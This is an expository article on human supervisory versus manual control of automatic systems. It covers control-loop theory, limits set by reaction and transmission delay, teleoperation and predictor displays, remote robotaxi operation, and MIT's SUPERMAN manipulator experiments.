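# Human supervision of automatic control systems, and when direct manual control is still best

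## Manual, automatic and supervisory control: what the terms mean

In supervisory control, a person chooses goals, gives occasional instructions and watches the results, while an automatic controller makes the moment-to-moment corrections. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, as do operators of power stations, chemical plants and planetary rovers. In manual control, the person makes the corrections by hand.

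Since the 1960s, specialists in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have argued that a person should set goals for automatic controllers and monitor them rather than steer every movement. But some tasks are faster or safer when a skilled person does them directly instead of supervising a computer. Both the principle and its exceptions are easiest to explain in terms of control loops.

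### The control loop

A person adjusting a shower feels the water, finds it colder than they want and turns the tap a little towards hot. Then they feel the water again. This cycle of measuring a state, comparing it with a goal and acting to reduce the difference is a control loop. Engineers call the goal value the setpoint, and the difference between the setpoint and the measurement the error. The person or device that uses the error to choose the next action closes the loop. If someone turns the tap to a remembered position and steps in without checking the water, the loop is open because no measurement corrects the action.

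Loops sit inside one another. Take an autopilot that holds a heading chosen by the pilot. Its innermost loop measures how steeply the aircraft is banking and moves the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings, until the bank matches a target. That target comes from a loop further out, which compares the aircraft's actual heading with the selected one. In a simple design,

target bank = K × (selected heading − actual heading),

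up to some limit, where K is a constant that the designer picks. With K = 1, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees to the left of its selected heading banks 10 degrees to the right, then levels out as the error shrinks to nothing. The pilot closes a loop around all of this, by comparing the aircraft's position with the route and the weather and now and then turning a knob to a new heading. The output of each loop is the setpoint of the loop inside it. The aileron loop makes many corrections a second and deals with one number. The pilot's loop may run once in ten minutes and take in a thunderstorm. So the question of who is controlling the aircraft has no answer until one says which loop is meant.

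### Three kinds of control

Under **manual control** a person closes the loop, continuously turning what they sense into movements of the machine. Control is still manual when complex machinery connects the operator's hand to the machine, as long as the operator keeps closing the loop. In the 1940s and 1950s Raymond Goertz of Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms for handling radioactive material from behind a shielded wall, as Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016) recount in *Telerobotics*. Operators controlled the first ones with a row of on-off switches, which was slow and awkward. Goertz then linked pairs of arms, so that the arm behind the wall copied the position of an arm the operator moved (master-slave control) and the operator felt the resistance the far arm met (force feedback). A remote machine of this sort, with its own sensors and motors, is called a teleoperator.

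Under **automatic control**, a device uses feedback to make adjustments without a person's continuous input. In a thermostatic shower valve, for example, a part expands as the water warms, which changes the mix of hot and cold.

Under **supervisory control**, a person intermittently instructs and monitors a computer that closes the control loop. The exact wording comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), which followed a workshop of the US National Research Council, gives a strict definition. One or more operators set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors, effectors (motors, grippers and other devices that act on the world) and the task environment.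 The automatic system that carries out the supervisor's instructions is the subordinate controller.

Sheridan and Hennessy also allow a broader sense, which covers a computer that condenses large amounts of data into a display, or that expands one command into many detailed actions without immediate feedback. Suppose an operator orders a remote arm to pick up a bolt, and the bolt has rolled a few centimetres. A controller that meets the strict definition detects the error through its own camera or touch sensor and corrects for it. A computer that meets only the broader definition may calculate every joint movement correctly but miss the bolt because it runs the movements open-loop. The supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, so the two systems can look alike until such an error occurs. The strict sense is the useful one for deciding when a person should hand over control, because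 only in that sense does the machine take over correcting errors.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, does not count advisory programs as supervisory control, such as those that help a doctor with a diagnosis or a geologist with prospecting. Such a program answers questions, and the person acts. It can become part of a supervisory system, for example in the control room of a nuclear plant, where it works alongside the computer that carries out commands.

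Supervisory control always includes automatic control, and many real systems combine more than one kind of control. Niemeyer and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from direct manual control, through shared control, to supervisory control. In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time.

### Where the principle came from

William Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control in IEEE Spectrum (1967) as a way to operate distant machines despite signal delays. Master-slave arms worked well across a laboratory wall, but sending a command to an arm on the Moon and getting a picture back takes about 2.6 seconds, and for Mars the wait is at least 188 seconds. With such delays, operators make a short move, wait to see the result and move again, so they spend most of their working time waiting.

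Ferrell and Sheridan's preferred solution was two levels of control, rather than a robot that could cope with every contingency alone. A computer at the remote site would run the arm directly, process sensor data and make simple routine decisions. An operator on Earth would occasionally set a sequence of subgoals, change the computer's settings and, if necessary, guide the arm. The operator would then send fewer, larger commands and wait less often. A second computer, beside the operator, would hold a model of the arm, so that the operator could try out a command and immediately see its predicted effect.

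They kept a person in the arrangement partly because a person could reduce the amount of searching the computer had to do. Daniel Whitney, then a doctoral student at MIT, was representing manipulation tasks as graphs. Each point of the graph stands for one arrangement of the arm and the objects, and each line stands for a possible move and has a weight. The computer looks for the path with the lowest total weight from the present arrangement to the desired one. For example, suppose a pair of jaws that can open and close moves over a 10-by-10 grid, with a block A to be moved and a block B in the way. The jaws have 2 × 100 possible states and each block has 100 positions, which makes 2 × 100 × 100 × 100, or two million arrangements. If a person sees that B must go first and orders "move B aside" and then "move A to its place", each search has to consider only one block, and the graph shrinks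 to 20,000 arrangements. A present-day computer could search two million arrangements quickly, but every further block multiplies the total by a hundred, so five blocks would give two trillion.

In the same IEEE Spectrum article, Ferrell and Sheridan made an exception for short delays, where they expected the operator to finish soonest by controlling the arm directly. They expected the advantage to pass to the machine as the delay grew. The delay is very long for the Mars rovers, which Niemeyer and colleagues give as an example of supervisory control in use. Operators define the goal of a movement, and the rover reaches it with its own sensors.

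In the following decade, the MIT group began studying undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed what engineers knew about controlling underwater vehicles and their arms remotely, and how the operator's job changes with the degree of automation. The report's ten-level scale of automation later became famous. Deep water raises some of the same difficulties as space. Divers and crewed submersibles are costly and at risk there, a long cable drags on an uncrewed vehicle, and a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which takes about a second to travel 1,600 metres. Brooks and Sheridan then built a supervisory system for an undersea arm and compared it with several kinds of manual control in their 1979 report, *Superman*.

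### The supervisor's five roles

The term "supervisory control" comes from management. A human supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy apply the analogy to machines and divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five roles. For example, the job might be to close a valve on a seafloor wellhead, with an operator on a ship and an arm on an underwater vehicle.

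The operator's first task is *planning*, which means deciding what the computer should do, in which steps, and when it should stop. For example, the plan might be to reach the valve, grip the handle, and turn it until it resists.

*Teaching*, which Sheridan and Hennessy call instructing, means getting that plan into the computer. The 1967 proposal included symbolic commands, which are typed words or codes, and analogic commands, which are movements of a hand control shaped like the arm. People find it hard to describe a position in space but easy to point to it, so an operator might type "GET" and indicate the object with a gesture.

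*Monitoring* means watching the automatic operation to check that it is satisfactory. It includes making small corrections to setpoints, such as slightly lowering the gripping force, while the automatic loop keeps running.

*Intervening* means that the operator interrupts the control loop to stop one task and start another, deal with an emergency or take over the arm by hand. Manual control is therefore still part of supervisory control, and the supervisor may have to use it at short notice.

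*Learning* is drawing on what happened in order to plan better next time.

A supervisor's roles operate on different time scales. While monitoring, the supervisor checks and adjusts the system at short intervals. At longer intervals, the supervisor intervenes and then gives new instructions. The supervisor revises plans based on experience only over a long period. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the work as a whole as "intermittent more than continuous, cognitive more than perceptual-motor". Someone who moves from manual control to supervision is therefore doing a different job, even though the physical result, such as a valve closing, is the same.

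Who performs a role also varies from plant to plant. In the nuclear power stations of the time, an extreme abnormality triggered the emergency system electronically. Operators then took the follow-up actions and handled less threatening failures entirely themselves.

Other versions of the list have six entries. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* puts diagnosing problems between monitoring and intervening. The extra entry is useful because a person can watch a display carefully and be skilled at the controls but still fail to work out what has gone wrong.

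### How predictable the task is

Brooks and Sheridan place supervisory control on a diagram with two axes. One is the degree of automation, from entirely manual to entirely automatic. The other is "task entropy", from prespecified to unpredictable.

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a task can be in any of several states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the states. A part that always lies in the same clamp has zero entropy. If it is equally likely to lie in any of 16 places, the entropy is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If it lies in one place half the time and in each of two others a quarter of the time, the entropy is 1.5 bits. In the MIT diagram, entropy more loosely means how much about a task remains unknown until someone starts it.

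A welding robot on an assembly line, where every car body arrives in the same position, belongs in the corner of such a diagram where the task is prespecified and the work is automatic. A salvage diver in a wreck belongs in the opposite corner, doing an unpredictable task manually. A person can also do a prespecified task by hand, though it is tedious. The remaining corner, fully automatic work on unpredictable tasks, would require what Ferrell and Sheridan described in 1967 as a robot with the same goals and ability as the supervisor. Supervisory control lies between these corners and is for tasks that are partly predictable. Brooks and Sheridan quote Sheridan's own account of the division: "We automate what we understand and can predict". He continued that we hope the supervisor will take care of the rest.

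A single point on the diagram cannot describe most real jobs well, though, because one job usually has both predictable and unpredictable parts. Brooks and Sheridan therefore distinguish absolute tasks from relative ones. In an absolute task, the arm makes the same joint movements every time, as when it fetches a tool from its own rack. In a relative task, the pattern of movement is known beforehand but the location is not. For example, the steps for unscrewing a nut (turn it anticlockwise, pull back slightly to feel whether it is free) are the same wherever the nut is. If the operator brings the arm's hand to the nut, the computer can recalculate the stored movements from that starting position. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* gives the general rule that the operator handles the unpredictable parts of a task and the subordinate machine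 handles the well-defined ones.

Entropy is also limited because calculating it requires a list of the possible states, and that list leaves out any event nobody thought of. Sheridan points out in his 1984 study of internal models that if a model gives a possibility a probability of exactly zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. A nut in an unknown position is an ordinary uncertainty, but the designer may not have allowed for a nut that an earlier crew welded in place. Unforeseen events of this second kind are a much stronger reason for keeping a person than ordinary uncertainty is.

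### Borderline cases

With cruise control, the driver selects a speed, and the car measures its own speed and adjusts the throttle. This fits the strict definition of supervisory control, but only for the speed loop. The driver still steers by hand, and so is a supervisor and a manual controller at the same time. Early cruise controls contained nothing we would now call a computer, but they can still qualify, since Sheridan and Hennessy accept a lift's relays as a subordinate controller. By that standard, anyone who sets a thermostat is also a supervisor. I see no way to avoid this and no harm in it, as long as readers remember that the term covers jobs as different as setting a thermostat and running a refinery.

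In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. In many designs the stick position sets a rate of roll, and the computer moves the ailerons to produce it. The computer therefore closes the innermost loop, but a pilot who flies an approach this way still has manual control of the flight path, because the pilot is continuously correcting it by hand. When the same pilot selects a heading and lets the autopilot hold it, control of the heading is supervisory. Whether control of a particular loop is manual depends on whether the person's input to that loop is continuous, not on how much computing happens between the stick and the control surfaces.

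A chemical plant has many small controllers, each holding one temperature, pressure or flow at a target value, or setpoint. An operator who looks over the displays and lowers one temperature setpoint by two degrees is supervising, and Sheridan and Hennessy count such adjustments as part of monitoring. But an operator who uses the same buttons to adjust the setpoint every few seconds, because the reading will not settle, has begun to close the outer loop by hand.

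The process industries use "supervisory control" differently. Nimmo recalls in *What is a supervisory system?* that in the early 1970s the term meant a computer that changed the setpoints of separate electronic controllers, for instance during the start-up of a polymer process, when the material's characteristics change. In Sheridan's sense, this arrangement is supervisory only if a person instructs and watches the computer.

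A guard who watches a warning lamp performs one of the five roles, but is a supervisor only if they can override the automatic system when the lamp lights. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of supervisory control is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button, which stops the automatic closing and reverses it. That one button is enough to make the operator a supervisor. A guard who can only telephone someone else is part of the alarm system, and the supervisor is whoever answers the telephone. An employer may call someone the supervisor of an automatic process without giving them the means or the time to change what it does.

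### The argument in five premises

The case for supervision over manual control rests on five claims.

1. Some loops need faster or steadier correction than a person can give.
2. A machine can do the well-defined parts of the task at least as well as a person.
3. Instructing the machine and checking its work cost less than doing the work.
4. A supervisor can still notice a failure and take over.
5. People deal better than machines with what nobody foresaw.

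If all five premises hold for a task, an automatic controller should close the inner loops and a person should set its goals and supervise it. The first three premises are reasons to automate the loops, and the other two are reasons to keep the person. The principle has an exception wherever a premise is false. Whether the premises hold depends on the task, the equipment and the person, so the principle can be right for one stage of a job and wrong for the next.

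If premise 1 is false, a person can correct the loop quickly and steadily enough without the machine, but the machine may still do the job better or more cheaply. The case for manual control is stronger when premise 2 is false, because the machine then cannot match a skilled person with good equipment. Brooks and Sheridan concluded from their experiments that supervisory control could improve on every form of manual control they tried except the master-slave arm with force feedback.

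Premise 3 is about the time and effort a task takes, including checking. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that an operator who does not trust a system spends extra time on its low-level functions, and that beyond some point the operator would rather do the task alone and is more efficient that way. This depends on how the operator perceives the system, whatever its actual reliability. They also cite a 1982 finding by Wood that fairly inexperienced operators may hand a task to a computer even when readily available evidence shows that they would do it better and faster themselves. An operator's choice between doing a task and delegating it is therefore weak evidence of which actually takes less time and effort.

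If premise 4 is false, the supervisor is not an effective safeguard. Sheridan and Hennessy traced this danger to the layered structure of these systems. Separating the levels is efficient in normal operation, but when something goes wrong it makes it very difficult for the supervisor to tell what state the system is in. A designer who accepts this can return to manual control, improve the displays, or make the automatic system safe without relying on a person to intervene.

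Premise 5 is the most important to the argument and has the least support in the early literature. Sheridan and Hennessy report a belief, current when they wrote, that a human supervisor is far better than any computer-based optimal controller in nonroutine circumstances. They explain this partly by engineers' inability to write down the system's equations, or the criteria for controlling it well, for such circumstances. That explanation concerns the machines and models of 1984 and leaves open how well people perform when they are surprised. If people did no better than the machine, the cases for manual control and for a human supervisor would both weaken, and full automation would be the natural choice.

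## Why people cannot close every loop: reaction time, transmission delay and instability

Some loops need faster or steadier correction than a person can give. Whether a loop does depends on how long a correction takes to have an effect and how the error changes in the meantime. Aircraft designers were among the first to need numbers for this, because an aircraft's steadiness in flight depends on the pilot's responses as well as the airframe.

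### A person as part of the loop

In the usual experiment, someone watches a line on a screen and moves a stick to keep the line on a mark. The screen shows only the error, and the disturbance is random, so the person can only react. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) presents recordings of a professional instructor pilot doing this with several simulated machines.

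With one machine, the stick set how fast the output moved (rate control), roughly as a steering wheel controls a car's heading at moderate speeds. The pilot's stick movements were then almost a scaled copy of the error 0.14 seconds earlier. With another machine, the stick set the acceleration, as in a spacecraft that keeps turning until the pilot pushes the other way. The pilot then anticipated by responding to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds.

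The pilot behaved differently with each machine, but the pilot and machine *together* behaved in much the same way each time. McRuer and Krendel call this regularity the crossover model. It treats the combination as an integrator with a delay. An integrator is anything whose output changes at a rate proportional to its input, such as the water level in a bath, which rises faster the further the tap is open. In symbols,

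rate of change of output at time t = w × error at time t − T.

T is the total delay, including the time that nerves and muscles take. The frequency w, in radians per second (a full cycle is 2π radians), measures how strongly the person corrects and gives the model its name. The loop closely follows changes much slower than w, but feedback has almost no effect on changes much faster than w.

A person who wants smaller errors can push harder, which raises w. The delay limits how far this can go. Suppose the error is swinging back and forth at frequency w. The output of an integrator lags a quarter of a cycle behind its input, which is π/2 radians, and the delay adds a further lag of wT. If the total lag reaches half a cycle, or π radians, each correction arrives when the error has already reversed, and it keeps the swing going. The phase margin is the distance from that point:

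phase margin = π − (π/2 + wT) = π/2 − wT.

At zero margin the swings never die away, and below zero they grow. Control engineers often choose a margin of 45 degrees, or π/4, which gives w = π/(4T). For a total delay of 0.2 seconds, w is about 3.9 radians per second, and for 3 seconds it is about 0.26.

McRuer and Krendel also derive a rule of thumb for what this means in accuracy. If the movement to be followed contains all frequencies equally up to some limit, and the limit is well below w, then

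(error ÷ movement)² ≈ ⅓ × (limit ÷ w)²,

where both sizes are root-mean-square averages. Take a movement whose fastest part completes a cycle in 6.3 seconds, which is 1 radian per second. With w at 3.9, the error is about 15 per cent of the movement. An operator with a 3-second delay can do equally well only if everything happens fifteen times more slowly, so that the fastest part takes about 94 seconds per cycle.

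The model describes only a practised person giving full attention to one variable and reacting to errors they could not foresee. A driver who can see a bend coming starts to turn before there is any error, and a pianist does not wait to hear each note before playing the next. McRuer and Krendel treat such behaviour separately. The limits above therefore apply to correcting unforeseen errors, and a skilled person can make planned movements much faster than one would predict from w.

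### Machines that will not stay put

Delay is more harmful when the machine is unstable, meaning that a small error grows by itself. A broom balanced upright on a palm is unstable, and so is an oversteering car above a certain speed. In the simplest case, the error grows at a rate equal to L times its current size, so if left uncorrected it multiplies by about 2.7 every 1/L seconds.

Suppose a person, or any other controller, pushes back in proportion to the error as it was T seconds ago. Then

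rate of change of error = L × (error now) − K × (error T seconds ago),

where K is the strength of the correction. K has to exceed L, or the correction would lose to the growth even with no delay. But a stronger correction also responds at a higher frequency, where the delay uses up more of the cycle. At the frequency w where the loop neither amplifies nor shrinks a swing, the machine's own response leaves a margin of arctan(w/L) radians, and the delay takes away wT. The loop is stable only if

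arctan(w/L) > wT.

The arctangent of a positive number is always smaller than the number itself, so the condition can hold only if w/L is greater than wT, which means that **LT must be less than 1**. A workable choice of K exists exactly when this is true, regardless of the operator's skill.

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, L has to stay below 5 per second. An error growing at that rate doubles in 0.14 seconds. The table lists the limits for three delays.

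| Total delay T | w at a 45-degree margin | w at which a stable machine starts to oscillate | Largest growth rate L | Shortest doubling time of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 3.9 rad/s | 7.9 rad/s | 5 per second | 0.14 s |
| 0.5 s | 1.6 rad/s | 3.1 rad/s | 2 per second | 0.35 s |
| 3 s | 0.26 rad/s | 0.52 rad/s | 0.33 per second | 2.1 s |

These are theoretical limits, and nobody can work right at them, because the range of workable K shrinks to nothing as LT approaches 1. A controller that also responds to the error's rate of change can in theory go somewhat beyond them. But for people, that kind of anticipation adds delay, as it did in the case of the pilot's 0.43 seconds.

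Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, devised a way to check the limit on people, using a test in which the machine becomes steadily more unstable until the person loses control. Allen and Jex, in *Visual-Motor Response of Crewmen During a Simulated 90-Day Space Mission*, gave this test three times a week to four men sealed in a space station simulator. Each man pressed on a stick to keep a line in the middle of a screen while L rose, and his score was the value of L at which he lost control of the line. Each trial took about a minute.

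Theory predicts a score of about 1/T, where T is the person's delay. Allen and Jex measured each man's delay in separate, steadier tracking sessions and found a correlation of 0.86 between its inverse and his score. Their plot of the scores has an axis from 3 to 8 radians per second, so the calculated limit of 5 is about right for a person.

The agreement is rough. McRuer and Krendel's pilot had a delay of only 0.07 seconds with a mildly unstable machine, which would imply a limit of 14 per second. They estimated that delay by eye, sliding one recorded trace over another until they matched, and it may be too short. A person's delay also varies with the task, so 0.2 seconds is only a convenient round figure.

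Practice helps only up to a point. The crewmen had about thirty hour-long training sessions, and their scores levelled off within roughly a hundred trials. Most improved a little more over the 90 days. Allen and Jex attribute most of the remaining delay in the simpler version of the task to nerve conduction and the mechanics of the arm, sources of delay that training cannot remove.

The same test is relevant to the word "steadier" in the premise. The man's unsteady hand was enough to set the line moving, so Allen and Jex did not need to disturb it. A person who closes a loop always adds some random movement to it.

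An automatic controller beside the machine can respond much sooner. If its total delay is a hundredth of a second, L can be as high as 100 per second by the same formula. Premise 1 is therefore true of very unstable machines. But a designer can often change the machine instead of automating its control, for instance by adding damping or moving its centre of gravity. Many loops are also slow and stable enough for any attentive person to control, such as the heating of a room that takes an hour to cool.

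### Move and wait

Controlling a machine from a distance adds a transmission delay to the person's reaction time. Whether that delay matters depends on how quickly the machine responds. O'Brien (1996), in *Task-level Control for Networked Telerobotics*, points out that a 2-second delay is insignificant for a robot that takes half a minute to respond and overwhelming for one that responds in half a second.

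Operators who face a long delay make short moves and wait for each result instead of steering continuously. Ferrell found this "move and wait" strategy in experiments with a simple arm that could move in two directions and grasp. His operators used it so consistently that he could predict how long a task would take with a delay from only the length of the delay, the time the task took without it, and the number of separate moves.

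The number of moves in turn depended on the precision required. Ferrell used an index of difficulty, the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to the permitted final error. In base 2, moving an object 16 centimetres to within 1 centimetre has an index of 4, and moving it to within half a centimetre has an index of 5. The number of waits rose linearly with the index, so each halving of the permitted error added about the same number of waits.

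A real arm has more joints, so its operators might behave differently. Black (1970) tested this at MIT in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, using a master-slave arm with six degrees of freedom (the hand could move in three directions and rotate about three axes). He switched off the arm's force feedback and delayed the camera's picture by 3.5 seconds by running one videotape through two recorders, the first recording and the second playing back. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate with a hole onto a peg. Each task had an easy and a difficult version, and there were 360 trials in all.

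All the students alternated between moving and waiting, although nobody had told them to. With the delay, the tasks took about ten times as long. Average completion time again increased linearly with the average number of waits, which extended Ferrell's result to an ordinary arm.

Most of the added time went into the final positioning. In the plate task, for example, reducing the clearance around the peg from about 13 millimetres to 3 made little difference when the picture was live, but made positioning significantly slower with the delay. Without a delay, the students had coped with the flat television picture by jiggling the object around its target until it looked right, but this did not work when each movement took 3.5 seconds to appear on the screen.

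Waiting was also hard work, because the operator had to hold the control arm still for 3.5 seconds at a time and even breathing could shift it. Black recommended a brake. Sometimes a student pressed the jaws against the table without noticing. The arm could then move only upwards, and the student wasted several cycles of moving and waiting before discovering why.

Force feedback would have revealed that contact, but it is dangerous when delayed. Sheridan explains in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that continuous delayed forces on the steering hand make the loop unstable, because the operator feels a push caused by an earlier movement and the hand gives way to it. He suggests sending back only brief, large forces, and cutting off the operator's commands while each force lasts. A long delay therefore takes away the force feedback that let one form of manual control match supervisory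 control in the MIT experiments without a delay.

### What a delay costs: an example

Pennington (1983), in *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays*, supplies numbers for a worked example. At a NASA research centre, four people steered a simulated arm to push a probe into a series of holes in a board, six insertions in all, with delays of up to 2 seconds. In the better of two control modes, the operator chose the direction in which the probe should move and a computer worked out the joint movements. The average time in seconds fitted the line

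time = 137 + 145 × delay.

The job takes a little over two minutes without a delay and about seven minutes with a 2-second delay. Each extra second of delay adds 145 seconds to the job, as if the operator waited out the delay 145 times, or about 24 times per hole.

The Moon's round-trip delay of 2.6 seconds is slightly longer than Pennington tested. The line gives a task time of 514 seconds, or about eight and a half minutes, which is tedious but possible. Even when Mars is at its closest, the round trip takes about 370 seconds, and the same line gives almost fifteen hours. That delay is far outside the range of the experiment, but the time spent waiting still grows in proportion to the delay.

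Suppose the arm can find a hole and insert the probe by itself, as fast as the person did. An operator who orders one insertion at a time and checks each result waits through the signal delay six times, and on Mars the job takes about 39 minutes. If the operator orders all six insertions at once, it takes about eight and a half minutes. Both figures leave out the time for composing the commands and assume that nothing goes wrong.

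Operators can get part of this saving without full supervisory control. In Pennington's other mode, the operator controlled each joint directly, and the fitted time was 460 + 399 × delay. A computer that only translated directions into joint movements therefore cut the time added by each second of delay by almost two thirds. The saving depends on how much of the task the operator can get done between looks.

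Pennington's subjects gave up continuous control at every delay he tried, even the shortest, a quarter of a second. Under the crossover model, they would not have had to give it up until the delay was much longer. If the person's own delay is 0.2 seconds, the total is 0.45 seconds, and the crossover frequency w could still be about 1.7 radians per second. Waiting was sensible, though, because Pennington had told them that accuracy mattered more than speed, and the board stayed still while they waited. The delay did not reduce their accuracy at all.

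Delay alone does not stop a person from closing a loop. If the task allows pauses, the operator can make a small move, wait to see the result, and move again, though this takes longer. A task that keeps moving does not allow this. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote surgery, subjects followed a path with a remotely controlled instrument. When they could set their own pace, they began to move and pause at delays beyond 1.5 seconds, which preserved their accuracy. When the experimenters imposed a pace that ruled out pausing, accuracy fell substantially beyond the same delay, and some subjects could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed. An unstable machine also imposes a pace, because its error keeps growing during every pause.

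### Showing the operator the present

One could object that the fault lies with the display rather than the operator, because the picture it shows is out of date. If a computer showed where the machine is now, the operator could perhaps keep steering by hand.

A predictor display feeds the operator's commands to a model of the machine, like the one in Ferrell and Sheridan's 1967 proposal, and draws the predicted result over the delayed picture. Designers first used such displays for submarines. NASA considered one for driving uncrewed vehicles on the Moon but sent astronauts instead.

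In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank tried the idea on a simulated submersible. Commands took a second to reach the vehicle by sound, and the link carried so little data that it could send only one coarse picture every 8 seconds. A newly completed picture showed a scene 9 seconds old, and the operator's first response to it reached the vehicle a second later.

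The operator used a joystick to steer along two ridges on a computer-drawn seabed. Without the predictor, the operator had to move extremely slowly, and following just one ridge took about five minutes and 40 pictures. With the predictor, a small square on the frozen picture responded immediately to the joystick, and the operator completed both ridges in three minutes and 23 pictures. Verplank concluded that manual control was not feasible under these conditions without such an aid.

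He also found that, even with the predictor, operators did better when they requested pictures than when pictures arrived on a fixed schedule. A scheduled picture often dated from before the latest movement and misled the operator. With pictures on request, the operator could use a form of move and wait by moving, stopping and then asking for a picture. The course took about as long this way but needed only a half to a third as many pictures.

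These results show that a display can make manual control workable in favourable conditions, though Verplank called them "at best preliminary". His simulated vehicle responded very simply, a computer held its height above the seabed, and there was no current. The lack of current is the most serious omission, because an operator using a predictor closes a fast loop around the model, and the real vehicle goes where the operator intends only while the model is accurate. If it relied on pictures alone, Verplank's model had to cover a gap of 10 to 18 seconds, in which an unmodelled current of a quarter of a metre per second would carry the vehicle 2.5 to 4.5 metres from its symbol. Verplank proposed locator beacons, which would shorten the gap to about 2 seconds, and a model that estimated the current from its own past errors.

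Sheridan thinks the method is useful for remote arms too, because an operator who trusts the prediction can make several moves before stopping to check. O'Brien adds that the robot's surroundings must be fairly controlled, since the simulation contains only what somebody programmed into it. If a fish swims into the path or a bolt shears, the operator learns of it no sooner than they would without the simulation.

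A predictor only partly rescues manual control, because it works well when the machine and its surroundings are predictable, and a subordinate controller could do the work under the same conditions. It is most useful for jobs that are predictable from one moment to the next but too rare or too varied to be worth automating. It is less promising for an unstable machine, because any mistake in the model grows at the same rate L as any other error.

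### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxis present the same choice. When a driverless car meets a situation it cannot resolve, such as an ambiguous road closure, a remote operator can either advise the car or drive it.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, described in 2024 how its staff advise its cars. The car sends a question with its camera views, and a staff member answers it, marks a lane as closed or proposes a path. The car's computer decides how to use the answer and keeps control of steering and braking. Baidu, which runs robotaxis in China, presented a system in 2020 that lets a remote operator take over the driving through a mobile network.

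A delay of a second or two in remote advice only makes the car wait slightly longer, but when someone drives the car remotely, the delay becomes part of the steering loop. Suppose the network and video equipment add 0.3 seconds to a driver's own 0.2. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 7 metres in that half second, and w at a 45-degree margin falls from 3.9 to 1.6 radians per second. To keep the car steady, the driver would have to make corrections less than half as strong. If the remote driver can judge the car's position only from nearby lane markings, the driver's own delay is probably longer too, because the task then resembles the one in which the pilot needed 0.43 seconds.

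At 5 kilometres an hour, the car covers only 0.7 metres in the same half second and can stop at any time, so the remote driver can move and wait, as operators of remote arms do. Remote driving is therefore much easier to justify for edging a stuck car around an obstacle than for carrying passengers along a fast road. A network's delay also varies from moment to moment, and the connection can fail altogether, so even a remotely driven car needs an onboard automatic controller that can stop it.

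## Hand control against supervisory control: the MIT manipulator experiments and what followed

Many jobs are slow and steady enough for a person to control by hand. The case for automating them depends on premise 2, that a machine can do the well-defined parts of a task at least as well as a person. Brooks and Sheridan tested this at MIT in the late 1970s by having people do the same undersea jobs by hand and with a computer's help. Their system, SUPERMAN (for "supervisory manipulation"), consisted of a six-degree-of-freedom master-slave arm from Argonne, a minicomputer and a console of special-purpose buttons. The operator saw the remote arm only on television.

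### A program for removing a nut

An operator taught SUPERMAN a job by moving the arm to each important position and pressing a button to record it. Other buttons entered commands such as "grasp" and "open". The program for unscrewing a nut had fourteen lines, which amount to these steps:

1. Move the hand onto the nut and grip it.
2. Turn the hand 180 degrees.
3. Pull back a short distance along the bolt.
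4. Measure the resistance. If it is above a threshold, the nut is still on the bolt, so undo the pull, let go and start again from step 1.
5. If the resistance is below the threshold, the nut is free, so stop and keep hold of it.

After each half turn, the computer tested whether the nut was free, so nobody had to tell it how many turns were needed. Removing a nut is a relative task, so the same program worked on any nut once the operator had brought the hand to it and pressed a button.

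The test in step 4 needs a measurement of force, which SUPERMAN got from the positions of the arm's joints. Each joint had a small control loop of its own, whose motor pushed in proportion to the error:

torque = k × (commanded angle − actual angle),

where k is a constant. If the nut holds the hand back, the joints stop short of their commanded angles, and the remaining difference is a measure of how hard the arm is pulling. For this reason Brooks and Sheridan did without integral control in these loops. An integral controller keeps adding torque until the error disappears, so the arm would have pulled harder and harder on a stuck nut, and the error would no longer have indicated the force.

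Operators could join programs. For example, one button could start the nut program followed by a four-step program for dropping something into a box. The most elaborate program threaded a bolt into a nut and could distinguish three outcomes. Too much torque during the first turn meant the threads had crossed. If the torque was normal, the arm pulled on the bolt, and too little resistance meant the threads had not caught. If the bolt held, the arm kept turning it until it was tight.

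Somebody had to foresee each of these outcomes. For example, the nut program had no branch for a seized nut. If a nut had seized, a general limit on force made the arm stop, back off and sound an alarm. The operator could also take over by pulling on the hand control.

### Six tasks and four kinds of hand control

Brooks and Sheridan compared supervisory control with four manual modes that covered the range then in use at sea: rate control with switches, rate control with a joystick, and master-slave control with and without force feedback. Operators worked with either one camera view or two.

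The six tasks were typical of underwater work:

- fetching a tool from a rack and seating its handle properly in the arm's hand;
- returning the tool to the rack, which meant fitting it onto two pins about 3 millimetres thick;
- removing a nut without dropping it;
- picking up thirteen scattered blocks and sorting them by size into two buckets;
- opening or closing a valve;
- filling a bucket with plastic beads, which stood in for marine soil, using a shovel.

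Of the seven subjects, four had trained for about 20 hours, two had practiced for only 3 hours, and the last, Brooks himself, had over 200 hours of experience and knew the system intimately. No task had more than three subjects, and the valve and digging tasks had only one. Each subject repeated each condition five times. Skill varied a good deal. One of the trained subjects was faster than Brooks after five minutes of practice and made fewer errors.

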